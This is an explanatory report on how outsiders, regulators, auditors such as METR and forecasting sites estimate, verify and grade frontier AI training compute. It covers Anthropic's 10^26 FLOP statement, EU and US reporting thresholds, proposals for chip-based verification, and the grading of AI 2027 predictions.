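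Other changes would have worked equally well. Nesov also considered halving the model's size and assuming a serving utilisation of about 0.3. With 325 billion parameters and the old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same total. He could tell from Anthropic's statement that his answer was too high, but not which assumption was wrong.

Anthropic's correction doesn't show that outside estimates are generally three times too high, so it would be a mistake to divide all of them by three. Anthropic spoke up because it thought people were overestimating its compute, and a developer whose compute people guess correctly has no reason to issue a correction. The estimates that get corrected publicly are therefore likely to be the bad ones. The size of the error is also unknown, because Anthropic gave an upper limit for "most" models and no figure for any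 particular one. If Opus 4.8 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Nesov's estimate was 15 times too high, but if "most" leaves out the model he had in mind, he may have been right.

The error also doesn't carry over to other methods and other companies. Nesov's number came from the economics of serving a model, while Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 came from chips and training time, so a mistake about serving costs would not affect it. If Anthropic is more efficient than its competitors, as it believes, outsiders who assume typical efficiency will overestimate Anthropic's compute but not other companies'. The Opus 4 models may also share much of their pretraining, in which case wrong guesses about four of them would amount to a single error.

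Another outside estimate held up better, mainly because it included a range. In its older list, Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It calls that figure speculative and notes that the model probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. McCandlish's statement covers only models from 2026, so it doesn't apply to Opus 4. Even if Opus 4 was also below 10^26, the lower half of Epoch AI's range, on a logarithmic scale, would still be possible.

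### The odds that Astra is the largest

Google is the biggest gap in the table. The largest Gemini model with a figure in Epoch AI's older list is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In the same list, Epoch estimates only that Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro were each probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because they perform at least as well as an earlier model above that threshold and Google had enough chips. Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as OpenAI, so it could have trained a model larger than Astra without anyone outside the company noticing.

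A short calculation shows how little even the better figures settle. Let a and b be the best estimates for two runs, and let the true values lie within factors f and g of them with 90 percent probability. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the run with estimate a is the larger one is

Φ( ln(a / b) / σ ), with σ = √[(ln f)² + (ln g)²] / 1.645

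where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take Astra at 9 × 10^26 and Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, both within a factor of three. The probability that Astra is larger is 73 percent. With the factor of 31 that Epoch AI's Speculative grade allows for Grok 4, it drops to 61 percent, although the estimate for Astra is almost twice as high.

Astra also has to be larger than every other model on the list, so its chance of being the largest can't be higher than its chance against its strongest rival. Against a Mythos at 10^27 FLOP, it has slightly less than an even chance. Taking Greenblatt's guess seriously therefore means putting the probability that Astra is the largest below one half, and lower still once Gemini is included, though Astra may still be the most likely single answer.

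### Runs that nobody has released

A list of released models also leaves out training runs that companies keep private. 机器之心 counts three internal models on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November 2026, and OpenAI's chart ends with an unreleased model from November. The public knows about these four only because the two companies were arguing about how to measure progress. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI didn't publish comparable histories in that exchange, so any charts they have of unreleased models remain private.

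An unreleased model isn't necessarily larger than a released one. Nesov guesses that even the strongest of Anthropic's three unreleased models is a new model of about Fable's size, trained with better methods. He expects the next real increase in size to come from the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027. He now guesses that run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16, down from his earlier guess of 6 × 10^27 in FP8. He made the same fourfold cut for Opus. That makes sense within one company, but both guesses will be wrong if he has misread the statement.

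A developer may train a large model and not release it because it performs worse than a smaller one, costs too much to run, or was only meant to help train cheaper models. Safety concerns can also delay a release. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. If Greenblatt is right about the size of Mythos, a list of released models would have missed the largest run in the world for four months. Other runs become public before they finish. Epoch AI's older list includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a note that the model was still in training.

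The only firm limit on a secret run is the number of chips available. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 440,000 Blackwell chips from mid-June 2026. Training a single model on all of them until early December, at 40 percent utilisation, would have taken about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16, or twice that in FP8. SpaceXAI shares the site with other users, so a run of that size is very unlikely. A run on a fifth of the chips would still have passed 10^27 FLOP without appearing in any public record.

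## What do regulators and outside reviewers see that the public does not?

A regulator may know about a training run that appears in no public record. Developers must notify the European Commission of their largest models, in principle before training begins, while American states ask mainly for safety documents. In 2026 Anthropic also let outside reviewers see internal compute data, though it decided how much they could publish.

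| Regime | Threshold (FLOP) | What developers report | Who can check | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification to the Commission, compute records on request | The Commission's AI Office | A summary of the training data, and a list of models |
| US Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | 10^26 | Training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department | No routine check | Nothing |
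| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 | Safety incidents and risk summaries to the state's emergency office | The attorney general | Safety framework, a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety incidents to the state | A new office in the financial regulator | Safety framework |

### The European Union

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information that shows the model meets the threshold. Large runs need chips reserved long beforehand, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines expect developers to estimate a run's total compute before pretraining starts. The Commission could hear of a run months before the model's release. The guidelines allow a 30 percent error, which hardly matters for the largest runs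 because a model at 10^26 FLOP is ten times over the threshold.

The AI Act also requires developers to record the compute and training time of their models. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, includes a form for this. Developers who sign the code fill in the compute, the training time and the method of measurement, and give these entries to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model don't receive them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's recording requirement applies to all five.

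The AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts and examine a model, including its source code if necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. These powers give developers a strong reason to answer truthfully, but the compute figure in the Commission's files is still self-reported. Nobody can work out how many operations went into training a model by testing the finished version, and the Act doesn't require developers to routinely let inspectors read their chips' logs.

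The public sees much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission's template asks for its size only in broad bands. For text, the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would include the dataset for Llama 3.1 405B and any larger one. The summary also doesn't give the number of parameters. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. A complete list would help show which models passed 10^25 FLOP, but it wouldn't prove it, because developers can argue that a model above that threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add smaller models on its own initiative. The list also wouldn't distinguish a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 10^27.

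### The United States

For a little over a year, the American government was entitled to better information than the Commission has now. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report ongoing and planned training of models above 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s in BF16. The reports were confidential, although at least one public forecast question depended on them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

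The reporting requirement was revoked four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies as the first model in its dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The cluster rule also allowed a company to do a run this large without reporting its cluster. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation needs a peak speed of about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the speed at which a cluster had to be reported, so the government would have depended on the developer to disclose the run.

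The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that withheld its compute records from the auditor would not break the law.

California's SB 53 is legally binding but doesn't require developers to report how much compute they used. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, add summaries of their risk assessments to each report, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks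 from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets if they describe the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

Each developer decides for itself whether a model has passed 10^26 operations. California's attorney general can sue if the developer is wrong, but someone has to suspect the error first, and an employee is more likely to do so than an outsider. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law.

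### What if the best models stay below 10^26?

Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. European law probably still covers most of the large Claude models, because its threshold is ten times lower. California's SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework if any of its models exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and Mythos or Fable may well do so. But SB 53 requires a report before release only for models above that threshold. If Opus 4.8 is below it, the law doesn't require a report, however capable the model is. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a competitor in the same position could stop publishing them.

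The answer also depends on which compute the law counts. SB 53 adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold, so the model is exempt. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the next release is a frontier model. A company that keeps extending one base model will therefore eventually pass the threshold, even if no single stage is large.

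Distillation is a way around this, because a distilled model is not a modification of its teacher and SB 53's definition doesn't mention the teacher's compute. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Negotiations with the governor then brought the Act closer to California's law. The earlier executive order set a threshold but had no rule for fine-tuning or distillation.

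In May 2025 the worry was that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover too many models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. It counted all models built on one base as a single model, so a law that counts every release would cover more. Anthropic's statement points to the opposite problem, that the threshold may leave out models at the frontier. Both problems can occur because cheaper chips push more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, while developers with the best methods need fewer operations for the same result.

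California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, beginning by January 2027, on whether to change the definition. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would cover more of Anthropic's models and many weaker ones, including Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, although the revenue test would spare small companies from most duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. An evaluator with access to the records could at least check whether a developer had correctly classified its models as above or below the threshold.

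### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has come closest to that role. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company opened many more of its records than it had for METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. That earlier work relied mainly on unredacted copies of the report and an internal review, with some sample data. METR's summary of the 2026 study, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists training compute metrics "in many relevant domains", the history of utilisation and algorithmic efficiency, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Outside estimators have to guess much of this information.

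Anthropic could turn down requests, and did so in a few cases it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's reliance on the company's own records falls short of strict verification, although false records would have been hard to keep up through eleven weeks of questions to many people.

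METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether a finding depended on the removed text. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

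METR has said publicly that it is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found. This rules out the simplest explanation for Anthropic's recent progress, but it is compatible with training runs of any size. For example, fourfold annual growth in compute is equally steady whether it starts from 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The review also dated some runs that the public hadn't known about. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022, which a forecaster counting only released models would have missed for four years.

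Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence, and METR has to trust Anthropic's records. METR itself wrote that readers must rely on it "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. A dispute that followed shows the cost. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive would also buy them more compute for experiments, and that the share due to AI is then below half. He uses a model in which

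software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't address this argument, which concerns compute for research in general. Settling the question requires knowing how fast Anthropic's research compute grew, and readers can't check that against the evidence METR saw.

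The review also lets readers compare a company's public and private wording, which is rarely possible. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that Anthropic thought a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible, yet most readers would have imagined a number well under 1.97. The phrase "less than 10^26 FLOP" is similarly loose, since it covers a run of 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

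Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to monitor measurements such as how the company divides its compute. If they could also say publicly whether a named model had passed a given threshold, they would settle many of the questions outsiders now argue about.

### How a technical check could work

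Researchers have proposed ways to confirm a run's compute without relying on anyone's honesty. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out the basic design. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form an inspector could later check. The developer would keep a record of every large run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large cluster in secret. An inspector would pick chips at random and ask the developer to show which run had produced each snapshot.

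The inspector doesn't need to visit every chip. If a run occupies a share p of a company's chips and the inspector samples k of them while it is under way, the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP in BF16 would take about 2.4 percent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. An inspector who sampled about 120 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A run of 10^25 FLOP of the same length would need a tenth as many chips, so the inspector would have to sample about 1,230, which is still feasible inside one company. This calculation fails if the developer has chips that the inspector doesn't know about, which is why Shavit's design depends on tracking chip sales.

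An inspector who has found a run still needs the developer's record, and some assurance that the record is true, to know how large the run was. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes how to check the record. Checkpoints saved during training divide the run into segments. The inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next with the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint on file. If the developer invented 100 of a run's 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeated 30 chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of hitting at least one false segment. Repeating 30 segments takes 3 percent of the run's compute, which for a run of 10^27 FLOP is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

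The paper also describes a test that needs less computation. For a short time, a model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than text it hasn't yet seen. An inspector can run a checkpoint on the data that the developer says came just before it and check for this improvement. If it is missing, the record is probably false. Under the paper's method, the developer must also commit to a random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, before the run begins. This prevents a dishonest developer from searching for a seed that makes a false record appear true. In experiments on models far smaller than today's, the tests caught all the previously published attacks.

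A committed seed would help check claims that a run was small. If the record starts from random weights that the seed determines, the developer can't hide pretraining done before the first checkpoint. But the record contains only the text the model learned from, so it can't show how much compute went into a teacher model that generated the text. Reinforcement learning is also harder to repeat than pretraining, because the model's attempts may depend on websites or other programs that have since changed.

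Some parts of a system for verifying training compute already exist. Developers save checkpoints so that they can restart after a failure, and cloud companies meter their customers' chip use for billing. An H100 chip can also prove to a remote computer that it is genuine and running approved software. But as far as is publicly known, no developer has let outsiders use these tools to confirm the total compute of a frontier run. The 2025 study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

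Falling compute requirements may weaken these schemes before anyone builds them. backslashN pointed out in December 2026 that some proposals for international agreements assume governments can monitor every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms, because only monitored clusters could make full use of them. If models below 10^26 FLOP are already at the frontier, about 29,000 H100s can train one in 100 days, or about 2,900 at 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to find and watch far more sites. The problem remains even if Anthropic's largest models took more compute, since smaller developers will also have this year's compute-saving methods in a few years.

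### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that inspection would expose their most valuable secrets. The record an inspector needs contains the training data, code and weights, which is nearly everything a competitor would want. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's report. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about.

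The usual reply is that an inspector can check a record without taking it away. The weights can stay in the developer's building, on computers with no outside connection, and the inspector can leave with only a yes or no answer. The chips can log hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the weights, which show whether the file has changed without revealing its contents. For documents, the law can treat regulators and the public differently, as California does when it requires developers to keep the unredacted text. thezvi, who would have preferred fewer redactions, suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it.

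Security is the harder objection. Stored checkpoints are extra copies of the weights that thieves could steal, and Anthropic notes that well-resourced states might try. Software that monitors a chip could also be used to spy on its owner or switch the chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A country that distrusts the chipmaker will not accept its logs as evidence. One answer is to attach separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined, but somebody would first have to develop them and show that they resist tampering.

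The case for secrecy depends on what the developer would have to reveal. A description of new training methods would clearly help competitors. They would learn much less from a training compute total rounded to the nearest power of ten, and Meta and DeepSeek have published far more detail than that. If an auditor confirmed, model by model, Anthropic's statement about 10^26, competitors would learn only which models are above that figure.

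## How have forecasts about training compute been resolved and graded?

Forecasting websites have to settle questions about training compute without an auditor of that kind. Users give probabilities for a future event, and an administrator later resolves the question by deciding, under written criteria, whether the event happened. If the criteria no longer give a fair answer, the administrator can annul or void the question, which closes it without an outcome and excludes it from everyone's score.

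### Four forecast questions

*Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2025. The community forecast, which combined the predictions of 32 users, was 90 percent. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that made companies report such runs. Metaculus annulled the question the same day, almost certainly for that reason.

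Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP, so the forecasters were probably right about the technology. But a Yes also required the government to learn of the model and declare it. A forecaster might have been 97 percent sure that somebody would train the model but only 60 percent sure that the government would then declare it, because a new president might cancel the order. Their forecast would have been 58 percent. The order was cancelled, but because the question was annulled, this forecaster would have received no more credit than anyone else for anticipating that risk.

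Metaculus could arguably have waited until the end of 2025 instead of annulling the question. Going by its title alone, the answer would have been No if the government had declared nothing by then. Annulling it avoided penalizing people who had reasonably expected the reporting rule to last, but it also treated whether the rule would survive as something forecasters didn't have to predict.

The American think tank RAND resolves its forecasting question with figures from developers and the research institute Epoch AI instead of the government. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened on 17 September 2025 and covers models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP and published before 1 June 2027. A developer's direct statement about its training compute takes priority over any estimate. If a developer releases a model without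 stating its compute, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's figure. They turn to experts or other research organisations only if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, which looks unlikely for now because Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an update to the model database on 24 November 2026.

RAND ignores Epoch AI's confidence grades, so a Speculative estimate of 10^27 counts as much as a Confident one. This rule is practical because Epoch AI gives most large closed models a low grade or no figure at all, and a question that required a Confident estimate might never get one. But it also lets a small modelling choice decide the outcome. For example, an analyst could defend a utilisation of either 35 or 40 percent for a 120-day run of GPT-6 Astra in BF16, but only 40 percent produces a Yes.

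The rule also makes a mistaken Yes more likely as the number of large models grows, because one estimate above the threshold is enough. Suppose that five models each took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the threshold, and that each of Epoch AI's estimates has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. Each estimate then has a 15 percent chance of being 10^27 or more. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is that high is 56 percent. With the Speculative grade's factor of 31, it is 90 percent. The actual chance is smaller, since Epoch AI checks its estimates against each other and the Speculative grade often overstates the uncertainty, but the errors still bias the resolution towards Yes.

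RAND will void the question if new information or a new estimate shows that a model published before 17 September 2025 had already reached 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is the obvious candidate, since one reading of xAI's bar chart puts its training compute at 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If a new estimate were 9 percent higher, RAND would void up to 20 months of forecasts.

The title of RAND's question refers to training a model, but the criteria use the publication date, so a model that a developer finishes in April 2027 and releases in July doesn't count. If Epoch AI publishes a qualifying estimate long after a model's release, RAND resolves the question as of the release date and doesn't score later forecasts. For example, if Epoch AI put Astra above the threshold in March 2027, a 5 percent forecast made in November 2026 wouldn't be scored. The criteria also don't specify which operations belong to a run,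 so in practice the developer or Epoch AI decides what to count.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, whoever creates a question usually decides how it resolves. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* includes the prediction that a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP would exist by the end of 2025. Traders gave it a 57 percent chance in October 2025 and were still trading it at 28 percent in March 2026, more than two months after the deadline.

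By then, the facts about 2025 were fixed, so the 28 percent was a forecast of what evidence would turn up and how the creator would interpret it. On Epoch AI's figures the answer is No, since Grok 4's training compute is only half the threshold, but the creator had named no source for this statement. As the year ended, the creator asked traders, who had bet on the answer, for evidence on each side. The creator had also left out the scenario's predictions about investment and power use, which are easier to check than training compute, doubting that anyone could check them for private companies.

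The oldest of the four questions didn't depend on a threshold. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) asked for a number at each of several dates. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day:

10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

Metaculus has resolved two of the dates, at 31,700 and 321,000 of these units. The table converts both results and the community forecast shown beside the higher one.

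| | PetaFLOP/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lower resolved value | 31,700 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Higher resolved value | 321,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Forecast for the higher value, lower quartile | 7,718 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| Forecast for the higher value, median | 16,980 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Forecast for the higher value, upper quartile | 37,330 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

The resolved value was 19 times the median forecast, a gap too large to be explained by any plausible error in that value. The value is given to three digits but is less exact than that. It falls within the range estimated for GPT-4 from leaked chip counts. If Metaculus based the resolution on GPT-4, it scored forecasters using leaked information.

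Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on this question in March 2025, although it had scheduled the last resolution for the end of 2030. It also lists a similar question, stated in FLOP, about the "highest estimated computation" in large training runs. The word "estimated" makes that question much easier to resolve, because an administrator only has to look up the highest published figure. But forecasters have to predict what estimators will publish as well as what developers will train.

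### The grading of AI 2027

The statement on Manifold comes from the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its section for late 2025 describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever company is in the lead. OpenBrain has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and its new data centres will soon allow training runs of 10^28 FLOP.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026, using the end of 2025 as the cutoff. For each quantitative prediction, the graders estimated a pace of progress, where 100 percent means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. They found compute growth mostly on pace, with the size of the largest training run as a possible exception. Their best guess was that no single run had used more compute than GPT-4.5's, but they wrote that they had "extremely wide uncertainty" and couldn't rule out a larger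 one.

An invented calculation shows how little the public figures settle. Let the pace be the share of the predicted growth, in orders of magnitude, that had happened by the end of 2025, starting from GPT-4.5:

pace = log(largest run / GPT-4.5) / log(10^27 / GPT-4.5)

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Largest run by the end of 2025 (FLOP) | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 | 75% |
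| 2.1 × 10^26 | Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 | 56% |
| 3.8 × 10^26 | Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 | 28% |
| 3.8 × 10^26 | Grok 4 at 9.2 × 10^26 | 91% |
| Any | GPT-4.5 itself | 0% |

Each row uses published estimates or estimates that follow from a developer's own chart. The prediction was nearly right or completely wrong, depending on which estimates are correct.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a review from that October, reached a different verdict, calling the scenario's 10^27 FLOP model "increasingly plausible". Its evidence was an experimental OpenAI model that had solved all twelve problems in a university programming contest, where GPT-5 had solved eleven on the first attempt. The review acknowledged that the experimental model might have used less than 10^27 FLOP. This caveat matters more than the contest result because, as the review also noted, GPT-5 had beaten GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

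Even the deadline was open to dispute. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's grading, a reader asked for the release dates of the scenario's first two models. The website placed them in late 2025 and late 2026, but a widely shared graph seemed to place them partway through 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is too late for the website's dates but might nearly fit the graph's.

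### Why the overall grade depends on the averaging

Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute. The graders averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave an overall pace of 58 to 66 percent. When they weighted every prediction equally, the mean pace was 75 percent and the median 84 percent.

The difference arises because most of the compute predictions did well. By prediction, compute has a weight of 7/15, or 47 percent. With five equally weighted categories, it would have a weight of 20 percent. Suppose the compute predictions had an average pace of 95 percent and the other eight an average of 57.5 percent, both in each category and overall. The two methods then give:

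By prediction: (7 × 95 + 8 × 57.5) / 15 = 75 percent

By category: (95 + 4 × 57.5) / 5 = 65 percent

These inputs are invented, but they reproduce the published gap. The median is higher than the mean because a few very slow predictions pull the mean down.

The AI Futures Project prefers the lower result because it considers compute less central than other measures of AI progress. Its forecasters are mainly unsure how capable models will be at a given level of compute, and they can track capability directly through benchmarks and other indicators. They therefore don't want nearly half of the grade to depend on compute.

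A better argument for their choice is that the seven predictions overlap. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a leading company's training runs, total cost and power use, all of which depend on how many data centres the company builds. Seven correct predictions about the same construction boom are worth less than seven about unrelated things. Averaging by category also limits the harm from a number that nobody can check. If the pace for the largest run is really 91 percent and the graders entered zero, the mistake lowers the average across all predictions by 6 points, but the average across the five categories by less than 3.

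The case against grouping claims by category is that the scenario contains seven specific claims about compute, and anyone measuring how often its specific claims came true should count each one. Categories are also partly arbitrary. Revenue and company valuation could form one category or two, and in 2025 OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while its valuation was well behind.

More seriously, a small category can rest on one poor measurement and still get as much weight as all the compute predictions together. The scenario's predictions about how much AI speeds up software research scored badly, mainly because its authors later decided they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. One of them replied in the comments that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. Averaging by category gives less weight to the uncertain training run but more to this speed-up, which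 is equally uncertain.

The choice matters because the AI Futures Project uses the grade to adjust its forecasts:

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

The scenario has AI taking over coding at the beginning of 2027. Counting from early April 2025, progress at 84 percent of the scenario's pace moves that date to about May 2027, and progress at 58 percent moves it to about April 2028. Both percentages come from the same 15 predictions, but the resulting dates are 11 months apart.

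In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the grade to 70 to 90 percent. It had dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, along with some old benchmark predictions, so the evaluation no longer covered the 10^27 model, and nobody had established whether that model existed. The graders also skipped the prediction about the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's name for the leading Chinese company, because they had too little data. But they called the scenario's 12 percent for China's share of compute "a reasonable estimate", though they said they had no great sense of the true figure.

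Removing predictions that are past their date keeps the grade focused on current progress, but it makes the two grades hard to compare, since part of any change between February and August may come from the changed list. The February grades are still useful as a record of what the graders believed then, but later disclosures about 2025 models won't change the new figure. The new grade led Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, to move his forecast date for automated coding one month earlier to account for a pace of 75 percent.

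### How other scorecards treat open predictions

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, splits the same scenario into 53 predictions, both quantitative and qualitative. AI agents collect evidence every week, and the project's author approves each change of status. The tracker uses six labels, two of which are for predictions without a verdict.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
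| Ahead | 3 |
| On Track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not Yet Testable | 9 |

The author reports that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent, are confirmed, ahead or on track. This percentage counts all 22 undecided predictions as if they had failed. The share is 61 percent without the nine that nobody can test yet, and 87 percent without the 13 emerging ones as well. Readers can calculate these shares from the public counts, but someone who sees only "51 percent" may think half of the predictions failed.

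None of the six labels fits a forecast of a 10^27 run in 2025. "Not Yet Testable" is misleading because the date has passed, and "Behind" would require knowledge that nobody outside the companies has. The author writes that compute scale-ups "have mostly slipped", whereas the AI Futures Project found compute growth mostly on pace. They may be judging different predictions, since the largest run could have fallen behind while total computing capacity grew as fast as the scenario predicted.

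The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a stricter timetable. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss, even if the evidence is still missing. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses since 2018, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partials. Both figures exclude nine open predictions.

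As a result, a lack of public information has usually counted as a miss. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every verdict, grades a 2022 prediction that DeepMind would train a certain kind of model with 10 billion parameters as a miss because there was "no publicly disclosed research" of the kind. DeepMind could have trained one without publishing anything. Another 2022 prediction was that a leading language model would train on ten times more data than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. It is graded a hit, based on a report that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. The ratio is 9.3, so the prediction narrowly failed even if the unconfirmed figure is right.

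In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion to train a single large model within a year. It later graded the prediction a miss, and other evidence supports that grade, at least for OpenAI. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released in 2024 cost about $480 million in total. The report now adds that spending has since passed the predicted level, but this is less certain than the miss, because the press estimate for GPT-6 Astra reaches $1 billion only at its upper end. Including failed runs and experiments could put the cost above $1 billion, but the prediction didn't specify that these should be included.

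The report also grades two different kinds of prediction as partial. It defines a partial as a prediction that had the right direction but missed a specific condition. In 2026, however, it also gave a partial to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections that year, even though the report came out before the November elections. It gave this unresolved prediction half credit but gave none to the one about the DeepMind model, whose outcome nobody could see.

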